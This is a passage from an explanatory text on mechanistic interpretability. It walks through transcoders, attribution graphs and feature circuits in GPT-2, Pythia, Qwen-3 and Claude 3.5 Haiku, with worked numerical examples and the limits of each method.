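Take two earlier features with decoder directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and a later feature with encoder row $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and bias −1. The dot products are 0.6 and 0.8. If the earlier features fire at 3 and 0.5, they contribute $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$ and $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, and the later feature fires at $1.8 + 0.4 - 1 = 1.2$. Other inputs change the activations but not the dot products:

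| Earlier activations | Contributions | Sum with the bias | Later feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0.5 | 1.8, 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0, 2 | 0, 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1, 0.25 | 0.6, 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

In the first row, the first feature has a weaker connection but contributes more because it fires much more strongly. In the last row, both contributions are positive but too small to overcome the bias, so the later feature stays off. A feature's contribution can differ from the effect of ablating it. In the first row, the first feature contributes 1.8, but removing it lowers the later feature by only 1.2, from 1.2 to 0, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

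To trace a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature, list its largest contributors, then list the contributors to those, keeping the strongest paths at every step. The paths end at the token embeddings, the vectors that the model assigns to its vocabulary before the first layer. The dot products of a feature's encoder row with these embeddings show, without any input text, which tokens would activate the feature directly. The researchers call these scores the feature's de-embedding. For one feature in GPT-2's first layer, the highest scores went to "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it probably responds to Eastern European surnames, especially Polish ones.

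However, the fixed term can be large by accident. Directions overlap in superposition, so $d_i$ and $r_j$ can have a large dot product even when the two features never occur in the same passage. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for Anthropic's interpretability research, measured how much such connections help or harm a trained model's predictions, and found helpful and harmful ones at every size. A list of the largest dot products may therefore include accidents and omit small connections that matter. Multiplying by the activations removes connections whose earlier feature is inactive, but the result no longer describes all inputs.

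### Attention and normalisation

The formula above covers two features at the same token. In the sentence about the war, however, the start year is several tokens before the place where GPT-2 has to choose the end year, so an attention head must carry the information across. A head does two things. It computes a score for each earlier token, which determines how much it takes from there, and it multiplies that token's vector by a fixed matrix, $W_{OV}$, before adding the result to the current position. If the head gives the earlier token a score of $s$, the contribution becomes

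$$s\, z_i(x)\,(r_j \cdot W_{OV}\, d_i)$$

The product in brackets still depends only on weights, but the score $s$ depends on the input in a complicated way, since the head computes it from the vectors at both positions. Dunefsky and colleagues follow common practice and treat the scores as fixed numbers taken from the run. Their method can therefore show what a head carried over from the start year, but not why the head attended to it.

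Normalisation adds another complication, because GPT-2 rescales the residual stream vector before each attention and MLP layer by an amount that depends on the whole vector. The researchers approximate this step as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate by comparing the vector's length before and after. In the worked example, a constant of 0.5 would halve the two earlier features' contributions to 0.9 and 0.2, leaving their relative importance unchanged. The bias would stay at −1, so the later feature would fire at only 0.1 instead of 1.2.

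### Transcoders against SAEs

A transcoder would be of little use if its features were harder to interpret than an SAE's, or if it approximated the layer poorly. Dunefsky and colleagues tested for both problems on small open models.

To compare readability, "Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" sampled 50 features at random from a transcoder in layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE trained on the inputs to the same MLP layer. The transcoder had about 44 active features per token and the SAE about 48, and their effects on the model's predictions were almost the same. A rater looked at the passages where each feature fired most strongly, without knowing whether it came from the transcoder or the SAE.

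| Rating | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

A difference of three features in 50 could easily be chance. The difference is larger among the interpretable features, where 16 of the SAE's 38 seemed to fire on a particular token whatever the context, compared with 6 of the transcoder's 41. The transcoder may therefore have learned more about context, though the samples are small and the ratings are based only on each feature's strongest examples.

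"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" compared the accuracy of transcoders with that of SAEs trained to reproduce the MLP layer's output, in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. The test replaced the layer's output with the transcoder's prediction or the SAE's copy, then measured how much worse the model predicted 3.2 million tokens of web text. Across a range of sparsity penalties, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs with the same number of active features, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models. This is a good result because transcoders have the harder task of predicting the output from the layer's input, whereas SAEs are given the output they have to reproduce.

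The comparison slightly favours transcoders because the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and then used it for the SAEs too. They acknowledge that the SAEs might have caught up with better settings. Their result is stronger evidence that transcoders are at least as readable and accurate as SAEs than that they are superior.

### Naming features without reading the text

A researcher who has read the texts that most strongly activate a feature may notice only the connections that fit them. To avoid this, Dunefsky and colleagues did nine blind case studies. They picked random features from the transcoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and tried to work out from circuits alone what each one responds to. They could see the position of the token where a feature fired and which earlier features contributed, but not the text itself. In seven of the nine studies, they also chose not to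 check which first-layer features were active, because those often stand for single tokens and would have revealed the text.

Feature 355, one of the successes, fired at 11.91 on token 37 of a hidden passage. The main contributors at that token led back to first-layer features whose de-embeddings were forms of the semicolon. At earlier tokens, the contributing features were for surnames, years such as 1971 and 1973, and an opening parenthesis. The researchers guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons inside academic citations. When they then read the passage, they found "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

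They counted five successes, two partial successes and two failures. In one of the five successes, they correctly predicted that the feature would be largely uninterpretable, so the method fully identified a clear meaning only four times. One failure came close. They guessed "biology" as a subject of study, but the feature also fires on chemistry, psychology and economics. They graded their own guesses and studied only one layer of one small model. Still, nine random features are a fairer sample than a few hand-picked ones, and guessing a feature's meaning correctly from circuits is much harder than finding a circuit to fit a known label.

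The partial success reveals a problem with the transcoders. The researchers guessed that feature 235 fires on past-tense synonyms of "to catch", but it responds only to the word "caught", and mainly in the passive. In the original model, it fired at 19.97 on "He was caught" and at 0.81 on "He caught the ball", a ratio of about 25. When the researchers replaced all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders, the feature still fired on "caught" but lost most of its preference for the passive, with activations of 16.45 and 9.00, a ratio of less than two.

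The citation feature's activation on "(Leisman, 1976;" also fell, from 12.48 to 4.86, when transcoders replaced the earlier layers. The accuracy test had swapped in one transcoder at a time, but a circuit that runs through many layers relies on all of their transcoders, and the errors can build up.

### How GPT-2 picks a later year

Researchers had already taken the year comparison apart without transcoders, so it offers a rare chance to compare two accounts of one computation. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model splits such a year into two tokens, "17" and "32", so its next token should be a two-digit number above 32. If the start year ends in $s$ and the model gives the ending $y$ a probability of $p_y$, the score is

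$$\sum_{y > s} p_y - \sum_{y \le s} p_y$$

A model that puts 90% of its probability on later years and 10% on the others scores 80%. GPT-2 averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences.

To find the parts responsible, they gave selected components the activations from a sentence whose start year ended in 01. If a component matters, it then favours years after 01 instead of years after 32, and the score falls. They found a handful of attention heads, which copy the start year to the last token, and MLPs 8 to 11, the last four of the model's twelve. When this circuit received the true start year and the rest of the model received 01, GPT-2 still scored 72.7%. With the inputs swapped, it scored −36.6%.

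Hanna and colleagues then looked inside MLP 10, which mostly affects the output directly. Most of its 3,072 neurons made almost no difference. The most important ones each raised the scores of some years and lowered the scores of others, but none of them computed "greater than". No single neuron could, because its activation only strengthens or weakens one fixed pattern of effects on the possible endings, and the right pattern changes with every start year. The effects of the top ten neurons added up to a rough version of the comparison, and including more neurons made it sharper.

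The same argument applies to transcoder features, since each has one fixed decoder direction, so the comparison must again be split across several features. Dunefsky and colleagues ran GPT-2 on all 100 sentences of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and ranked the features of their MLP 10 transcoder by how much each one's activation varied across the sentences. They then multiplied the top features' decoder directions by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, which gives each feature's direct effect on every possible ending. The three features that varied most respond to start years in certain ranges and raise the logits of the years that follow.

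As a simplified example, suppose one feature fires for start years in the 20s and makes every ending from 30 up more likely, while another fires for start years in the 30s and does the same for every ending from 40 up. The cutoff then moves with the start year, even though each feature always favors the same endings. For a start year of 25, these two features would miss the valid endings 26 to 29, so a sharper cutoff needs more features with overlapping ranges.

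The weights supported this account independently of the sentences. Dunefsky and colleagues took head 1 in layer 9, which is part of the earlier circuit, and looked for the first-layer features with the strongest fixed connections through it to the important MLP 10 features. Two-digit numbers were among the top tokens in the de-embeddings of these first-layer features. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

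### Fewer features than neurons

To test whether transcoder features describe the computation more compactly than MLP 10's neurons, Dunefsky and colleagues kept the transcoder's top $k$ features, set the rest to zero and measured the score. They did the same with the neurons, ranked in the same way. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, while many more neurons were needed to reach the same level. Even the full transcoder didn't quite match the original model.

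The advantage lasted until $k$ reached 24, where the score dropped sharply. The 24th feature caused the drop, and removing it restored most of the lost score. The researchers suggest that the feature hurts because it raises all the years about equally. That can't be the whole explanation, because adding the same amount to every year's logit doesn't change the years' relative probabilities, and the score compares only those years. The harm must come from the remaining unevenness in the feature's direct effect, or from what MLP 11 does with its output. The researchers removed the feature after seeing that it was harmful, so the improved curve somewhat overstates the transcoder's performance.

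Ranking by variance raises another doubt, because a neuron that varies a lot across the sentences would rank near the top even if it didn't affect the choice of year. Hanna and colleagues instead ranked neurons by their effect on the score, and their top ten already gave a rough comparison. Ranking features by variance has the same problem, but perhaps to a lesser degree, since fewer features are active.

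Later work on another task suggests that method matters a lot. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". Earlier comparisons had often used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output instead of the neurons themselves. Using the neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better estimate of each neuron's effect as well, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, and the circuits were as small as those built from SAE features. This doesn't overturn the result on years, because the comparison was with SAEs on a different model, but it does show that a poor choice of what to count as a neuron can make neurons look much worse than they are. The transcoder and neuron accounts may also overlap, since Shabalin and Piotrowski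 found that many transcoder features in late layers closely match single neurons.

Neither account describes a general concept of "greater than". Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 sentences in which the order was reversed, such as "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17". The right answer was now a smaller number, but GPT-2 still favoured larger ones, using the same circuit. When they wrote that one number "is smaller than" another, GPT-2 repeated the first number. They place the mechanism between memorised facts and real arithmetic. "An ending later than the start year" describes the circuit's output better than "greater than" does, but even that label doesn't fit the reversed sentences, where the circuit is also active. Dunefsky and colleagues used a single form of sentence, so their experiment didn't test whether the range features also fire in reversed sentences.

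### Skip transcoders

Sparsity limits what a transcoder can imitate. As long as the same $k$ features stay active, a small change in the input can change the output only along those $k$ decoder directions. The Pythia-410M transcoder averaged about 44 active features per token, while the residual stream has 1,024 dimensions. The real MLP layer has far more active neurons, so a small change in the input can change its output in many more directions.

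A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from the input to the output:

$$\mathrm{TC}_{\text{skip}}(x) = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i + W_{\text{skip}}\, x$$

The new matrix can model whatever part of the layer's behaviour is roughly linear, so the features only need to model the rest. Because $W_{\text{skip}}$ is the same for every input, the factorisation still holds. Through the skip path, an earlier feature $i$ contributes $z_i\,(r_j \cdot W_{\text{skip}}\, d_i)$ to a later feature $j$, where $z_i$ depends on the input and the term in brackets depends only on the weights. However, the matrix acts on every token and has no features of its own, so part of the layer's computation is no longer in the dictionary that researchers can read.

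Transcoders have since been trained on much larger models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released them for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, over 200 times as many as GPT-2 small. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* describes both standard and skip transcoders, and gives the partly linear behaviour of MLP layers as a reason for the skip version. *Circuit Tracing* uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features help predict the outputs of later layers too, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still uses single-layer transcoders, with 163,840 features each, to trace circuits in Qwen-3 models.

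### The part that the features leave out

No transcoder predicts its layer's output perfectly, and the error, $\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)$, may contain something important. Researchers can add this error to a circuit as a separate node, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does. The contributions then add up to the model's real activations, so errors don't build up from layer to layer. But the error node is unlabeled and isn't broken down into features. If much of the signal passes through it, the circuit shows where that part of the computation happens but doesn't explain it.

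A small error wouldn't settle the matter either, because two different procedures can give the same answers. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can end up with the wrong one. The layer to imitate takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, which two ReLU units per number can do exactly:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

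When trained on random lists, the transcoder learned almost exactly these units. Olah then changed the training data so that about 5% of it was a single repeated list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed a feature that recognises this list and produces the whole answer at once, and the three ordinary features for those places no longer fired on it. The layer itself treats every number separately and has no special response to that list.

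The sparsity penalty causes this merging, just as it causes feature absorption. A merged feature in an SAE still gives a valid, if awkward, description of what an activation contains, but in a transcoder it gives a false description of how the layer works, and that description may fail on inputs unlike the training data.

To fix this, Olah proposes comparing derivatives as well as outputs. A small change to the second number never affects the first result in the real layer, but it does in the transcoder with the memorised list. Adding a penalty for such differences removed the memorising feature, although the ordinary features for those three places stayed slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary, and expects that superposition makes a perfect match undesirable in real models. He also notes that each transcoder replaces only one layer and has to predict that layer's true output,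 which limits how much its procedure can differ from the layer's.

This possibility applies to the year comparison. The neurons that Hanna and colleagues found contribute to the answer within GPT-2 itself, while the features for ranges of years belong to the transcoder. Those features fit the outputs of MLP 10 fairly well, but a sparsity penalty would favour a few broad features even if the layer built up the comparison from many small, overlapping effects. One way to check would be to compare the derivatives of MLP 10 and its transcoder on the 100 sentences.

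## From Dallas to Austin: following features across layers

A dictionary for one layer can reveal a step in a model's computation only if the model has completed that step by that layer and later layers still use the result. Claude 3 Sonnet's answer to the question about Kobe Bryant happened to meet both conditions, so Templeton and colleagues could trace "Sacramento" to middle-layer features such as those for California and the Lakers. They learned much less from other prompts. Anthropic's researchers later built a single dictionary that covers every layer of a model, and used it to trace how a newer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gets from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin".

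### What the middle layer shows

Ablating every active feature takes a separate run of the model for each one, so Templeton's team also used a cheaper estimate called attribution. Let $g$ be the gradient of the difference between the logits of "Sacramento" and "Albany". It measures how that difference changes when the activation moves slightly in any direction. A feature with strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$ then gets the score

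$$f_i\,(g \cdot d_i)$$

A feature at strength 20 whose direction has a dot product of 0.01 with $g$ has an attribution of 0.2, while one at strength 4 with a dot product of 0.5 has an attribution of 2. The first would rank near the top by strength, but the second has ten times the estimated effect. On the Bryant prompt, the ten features with the largest ablation effects included eight of the ten with the highest attributions, but only three of the ten most active.

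The team's other example was the sentence 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels', which Claude completes with "sad". Of the two features with the largest effects, one represents wanting to be alone and is active from the word "alone" onwards, and the other represents sadness and is active on "John feels". So by the middle layer, Claude has begun to predict an emotion but still uses what John said. The dictionary doesn't show whether the first feature led to the second, because both are already present in the only layer it covers.

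On the prompts where attribution found no interesting steps, Templeton and colleagues suspected that most of the relevant computation happened before or after the middle layer, and early results from dictionaries at other layers supported this. Training one dictionary per layer would help capture that computation, but researchers would still have to work out which features in different layers belong together.

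### One concept in several layers

Part of the difficulty is cross-layer superposition, where several layers each compute part of a concept. Suppose that two neighbouring MLP layers together represent four American states:

| State | Layer 5 adds | Layer 6 adds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Ohio | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Utah | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
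| Iowa | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

A dictionary for layer 5's output doesn't separate Texas from Ohio, and one for layer 6's output doesn't separate Texas from Utah. Each would contain features that look polysemantic, although the two layers together distinguish all four states. A dictionary for the residual stream after layer 6 would represent the sums, but not how the two layers produced them.

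Features also repeat across layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic researchers gave a small 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which it completes with "Denmark". When they traced the answer with a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next.

One likely reason is that the residual stream vector grows as it passes through the model. If it became 10% longer at every layer, it would be about 6.7 times as long after 20 layers, and anything an early layer wrote would shrink to 15% of its original size relative to the stream. Each layer rescales the stream before reading it, so the model has to keep amplifying information that later layers will need.

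In 2024, Jack Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers proposed the crosscoder, a dictionary whose features can read from several layers and help rebuild the activations of all of them. A crosscoder could give each state in the table its own feature, and could represent Copenhagen with one feature instead of a chain of features. But a feature that reads layer 6 can't explain how the model computed layer 6 from layer 5, because the feature's input already contains the result.

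### Cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder shares features between layers but keeps the order of the computation. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, and helps predict the output of that layer's MLP and of every later MLP. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features that read there fire at strengths

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell)$$

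and the prediction for the MLP at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from that layer's features and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^k$$

A Copenhagen feature that reads at layer 1 can therefore supply the Copenhagen part of seven MLP outputs on its own. Training minimises the squared errors over all layers plus a sparsity penalty:

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert d_i^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

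Here $y^\ell$ is the true output of the MLP, $d_i^\ell$ joins all the feature's decoder directions into one vector, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings the researcher chooses. Tanh is almost proportional to its input when the input is small, and levels off at 1. For example, $\tanh(0.1)$ is about 0.1, $\tanh(3)$ is about 0.995 and $\tanh(6)$ is almost exactly 1, so doubling the strength of a strongly active feature barely raises the penalty. This avoids most of the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes.

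The team trained these transcoders on the 18-layer model and on Haiku:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The extra decoders require a lot of computation. The small model has MLPs in only 17 of its layers, so a feature that reads at the first of these needs 17 decoder directions and one that reads at the last needs one, for an average of nine. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the team estimates that a transcoder with 5 million features would take about 3,800 hours of computation on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. They found that cross-layer transcoders did at least as well as per-layer ones for the same amount of training computation, because they needed far fewer features.

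### From a replacement model to a graph

The team builds what it calls a replacement model by swapping all of a model's MLPs for the transcoder's predictions and keeping the attention layers. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The team used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so the figure leaves out the easiest tokens. The test is also hard because errors in early layers change the input to every later layer. Still, a researcher who relied on the replacement model alone would be studying the wrong answer on half of these prompts. The figure doesn't apply to Haiku, whose transcoder has a larger reconstruction error.

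For any one prompt, the team corrects the mismatch by adding the transcoder's error at each layer and token back in as a constant, and by freezing the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. This local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly. Because it is built to match, the agreement is no evidence that the two models work in the same way, and they can still respond very differently when the activations change.

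An attribution graph is a diagram of this local model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely output tokens. As in Dunefsky and colleagues' method, the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is the product of the activation $a_s$ and a weight $w_{s \to t}$. The weight now sums the effects of all the decoder directions that feature $s$ has between the two layers, including effects through the frozen attention heads. A feature's incoming edges sum to its reading before the JumpReLU.

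Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team keeps only the most influential nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge, scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and put the results in a matrix $A$. The influence of one node on another along paths of every length is then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \ldots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Take the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and suppose the graph had only a few nodes, with these invented shares:

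| Node | Where its input comes from |
|---|---|
| The output "Austin" | "Say Austin" 60%, Texas 20%, Dallas 10%, errors 10% |
| "Say Austin" | Texas 50%, "say a capital" 30%, errors 20% |
| Texas | Dallas 80%, errors 20% |

The "say Austin" feature makes the model more likely to write "Austin". The Dallas feature's direct edge to the output is only 0.10, but the feature also contributes $0.20 \times 0.80 = 0.16$ through Texas and $0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.80 = 0.24$ through Texas and then "say Austin", for a total influence of 0.50. The same calculation gives 0.32 for the errors, so about a third of the explanation would end in nodes that nobody can interpret. For a real sentence about telephone interviews, the errors' share was 0.39 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.63 with per-layer ones.

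The team's default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the graph that remains. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500. The graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers read the features' top examples and group similar features by hand into "supernodes". The team tried grouping them automatically, but no method was good enough, so the simple diagrams in their publications depend partly on judgement.

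### The Texas step

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes the Dallas prompt with "Austin". It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised that sentences about Dallas and capitals end in "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports both routes in the graph. Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin". Other edges run directly from the Dallas features to "Austin".

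To check this in Haiku itself, the team inhibited one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal strength. They had chosen the labels and groups before measuring the effects. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for the word "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the team inhibited "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. The model therefore seems to handle the state and the type of answer fairly separately.

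For the clearest test, the researchers made a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and took the California features from it. When they ran the Dallas prompt again with the Texas features inhibited and the California ones activated, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer. Similar swaps worked with other places, but the features for places that weren't American states had to be activated more strongly, perhaps because they fit less naturally into this circuit.

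As with Golden Gate Claude, such a strong intervention doesn't show how much the normal answer depends on this route. A swap on a different question, such as the largest city in the state, would show whether the California features supply the state or just favour "Sacramento". The inhibition results suggest that they supply the state, since "say a capital" had its own effect on the answer.

Some of the team's other checks are weaker than they look. To avoid counting a feature's effect twice, the researchers change its contribution to the MLP outputs over a range of layers and hold those outputs fixed while the rest of the model runs. *Circuit Tracing* notes that this almost guarantees the direct effects that the graph predicts, because the effects and the predictions follow from the same weights. Effects later in the model are a better test, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes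 in the model's answer.

The labels are also rougher than they appear in the diagram. One of the Texas features responds to law and government in Texas, which has little to do with this question. Another feature typically fires just before the word "Austin" and makes that word *less* likely. The team suspects that such features regulate the model's confidence, but isn't sure why they are so common in late layers.

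Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from these successes, and say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of what the model does. The Dallas result is good evidence that Haiku can take a step like this internally, but it can't show how often Haiku does so.

### Open tools and a study of planning

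Haiku's weights are private, but outsiders can now build attribution graphs for open models. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a free library that finds, prunes and displays the graph for a single prompt, then lets the user change features and see the effect. It works with per-layer or cross-layer transcoders on models of up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open tools stopped at about 2 billion. People who don't write code can use it through Neuronpedia, the website where Louapre first steered his Eiffel Tower feature.

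*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used the library to study whether Qwen-3 models plan ahead. A model that writes "Someone who handles financial records is" and means to continue with "accountant" has to write "an" first. The researchers say that a model plans only if an internal representation of a later word causes it to write both that word and a context that suits the word. By this standard, a model that activates "Austin" while reading "The capital of Texas" isn't planning, because it would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

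All five models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, usually wrote "a" where it was right. The two smallest never wrote "an", and only the largest wrote it in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. In the largest model's graphs, features for "accountant" activated features for saying that word, and these made "an" more likely. Setting such planning features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five in the cases where models had failed made "an" much more likely, but multiplying random features didn't help. Neither change to the planning features had much effect where "a" was right, probably because "a" is the more common article and models can choose it without planning.

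The researchers also checked whether an "accountant" feature just happens to make the word "an" more likely directly. They strengthened the planning features again but froze all other features, leaving only their direct effect. The improvement largely disappeared, which suggests that the features in between matter. Even the models that usually failed had some planning features. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had far fewer of them active when they failed than when they succeeded.

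Longer plans were rarer in the Qwen-3 models. They often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom used it to shape the words leading up to it. Lindsey and colleagues had asked Haiku for a line to follow "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote its line about a starving rabbit, and changing them there changed the last word. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Model size may not fully explain the difference, since the Qwen-3 study used per-layer transcoders and Haiku was also trained differently.

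### Attention, errors and silent features

Because the attention patterns are frozen, these graphs, like the GPT-2 circuits of Dunefsky and colleagues, don't show why a head attends to a particular token. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but omits the important step, in which a head finds that token because it follows an earlier "Aunt". When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the graph shows a "B" feature but not how the model picked 1945.

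*Circuit Tracing* says that this makes some graphs "essentially useless", and that attention wasn't central in its case studies. The team could explain an attention score by crediting pairs of features, one at each of the two tokens, but 100 active features at each token would make 10,000 pairs for every attention head. Hanna and colleagues mention in describing their library that other researchers have begun to add dictionaries for attention or the residual stream.

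Error nodes can hide just as much. Haiku refused a request for malicious software in which the team had garbled the letters, but they couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal because almost every node on the garbled words was an error node. They point out that the prompt is unlike the transcoder's training data, and that they found mechanisms on other prompts despite the errors. Larger dictionaries reduced the share of errors, but with diminishing returns.

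A feature can also matter because it is inactive. In Haiku, features that represent being unable to answer a question are active by default in conversations, and features for familiar names suppress them. The graph for a question about Michael Jordan leaves out the suppressed features because it includes only active ones. The researchers found them by comparing Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin. This comparison works well when someone already suspects which features might be missing, but there are tens of millions of inactive features to choose from.

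### From one prompt to many

Each graph explains one output on one prompt. To see whether the same features recur, the team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, and larger transcoders had more specific features. Two graphs could therefore show different features with the same function. Grouping features into supernodes helps within one graph, but the groups have to change from prompt to prompt.

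For a view across prompts, the team turned to the fixed weights between features. To filter out accidental connections, they multiply the weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by a measure of how strongly $i$ fires when $j$ is active:

$$V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large sample of text. The result is zero if the two features never fire together. This includes cases where feature $i$ always keeps feature $j$ off, so the method misses some inhibition.

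The fixed weights were easiest to read for addition, where the team could test all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, a complete check that few other subjects allow. Features for a number ending in 5 receive input from features for adding 6 and 9, and from others for adding 7 and 8. For 36 + 59, one path computes the last digit and others estimate the size of the answer. When the researchers inhibited the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, changing only the last digit.

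### The right answer by a different route

The cross-layer design increases the risk that a graph misrepresents the original model's mechanism. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapses this chain into features that read at layer 1, which makes the graph much easier to follow. But if the original model does reinforce these features over several layers, the shorter graph is wrong about how it reaches "Denmark".

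The team hopes such differences are limited because they train on a broad range of text and because the transcoder has to match every MLP's output, not just the model's final answer. They also measured the differences in the 18-layer model. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When they perturbed the original and the local replacement in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later. The differences grew from layer to layer, and the largest dictionaries did slightly worse than smaller ones.

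On these figures, a short link such as the one from Dallas to Texas is more trustworthy than a long chain of individual features. The team mostly tests the graphs by changing whole groups of features and checking that the effect goes in the expected direction, often using whichever layer gives the strongest result. The graphs' predictions are much more detailed than these tests check. The researchers hope to train future transcoders directly for faithfulness, as Olah did in his toy model.

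## Concepts that one token or one direction cannot show

A cross-layer transcoder links features in different layers, but like the other dictionaries described so far, it computes its features separately for each token. These dictionaries also treat a concept as one direction, which is either absent or present at some strength. Both simplifications work well for the Golden Gate Bridge, which a text can mention in a few words. They work less well for the plot of a story, which lasts for hundreds of tokens, or for the number of characters in a line of text, which can take 150 different values.

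### Why a lasting topic can flicker

A sparse autoencoder's training loss is a sum over tokens, and each term depends on a single activation. Shuffling the recorded activations into a random order would leave the sum unchanged, so the loss doesn't reward a feature for staying active through a whole passage. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, express this as an assumption about probability. Minimising the loss is equivalent to finding the most probable feature strengths, given the activations and a starting assumption of

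$$P(z_1, \ldots, z_T) \propto \prod_t e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

Here $z_t$ lists the feature strengths at token $t$, and $R$ is the sparsity penalty. Because the product has a separate factor for each token, knowing which features are active at one token gives no information about which are active at the next.

When Lubana and colleagues expressed a token's activation as a combination of the activations of the preceding 500 tokens, they could account for up to 80% of its variance. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B, 500 random vectors would account for only about 22%. They also found that activations occupy more dimensions as a text goes on, while the usual loss is based on the assumption that the number of active features stays about the same.

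A limit on active features can make a steady concept look unsteady. Suppose a passage about plant biology keeps the topic's direction at strength 2 throughout, and the dictionary keeps the two largest readings at each token:

| Token | Topic reading | Other readings | Does the topic feature fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Plants" | 2 | 3, 1 | Yes |
| "convert" | 2 | 1, 1 | Yes |
| "sunlight" | 2 | 4, 3 | No |

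The topic is equally present at all three tokens, but its feature is inactive on "sunlight" because two other features have larger readings there. Absorption could have a similar effect. For example, if a feature for "chlorophyll" included the plant-biology direction, the plant-biology feature could be inactive on that word.

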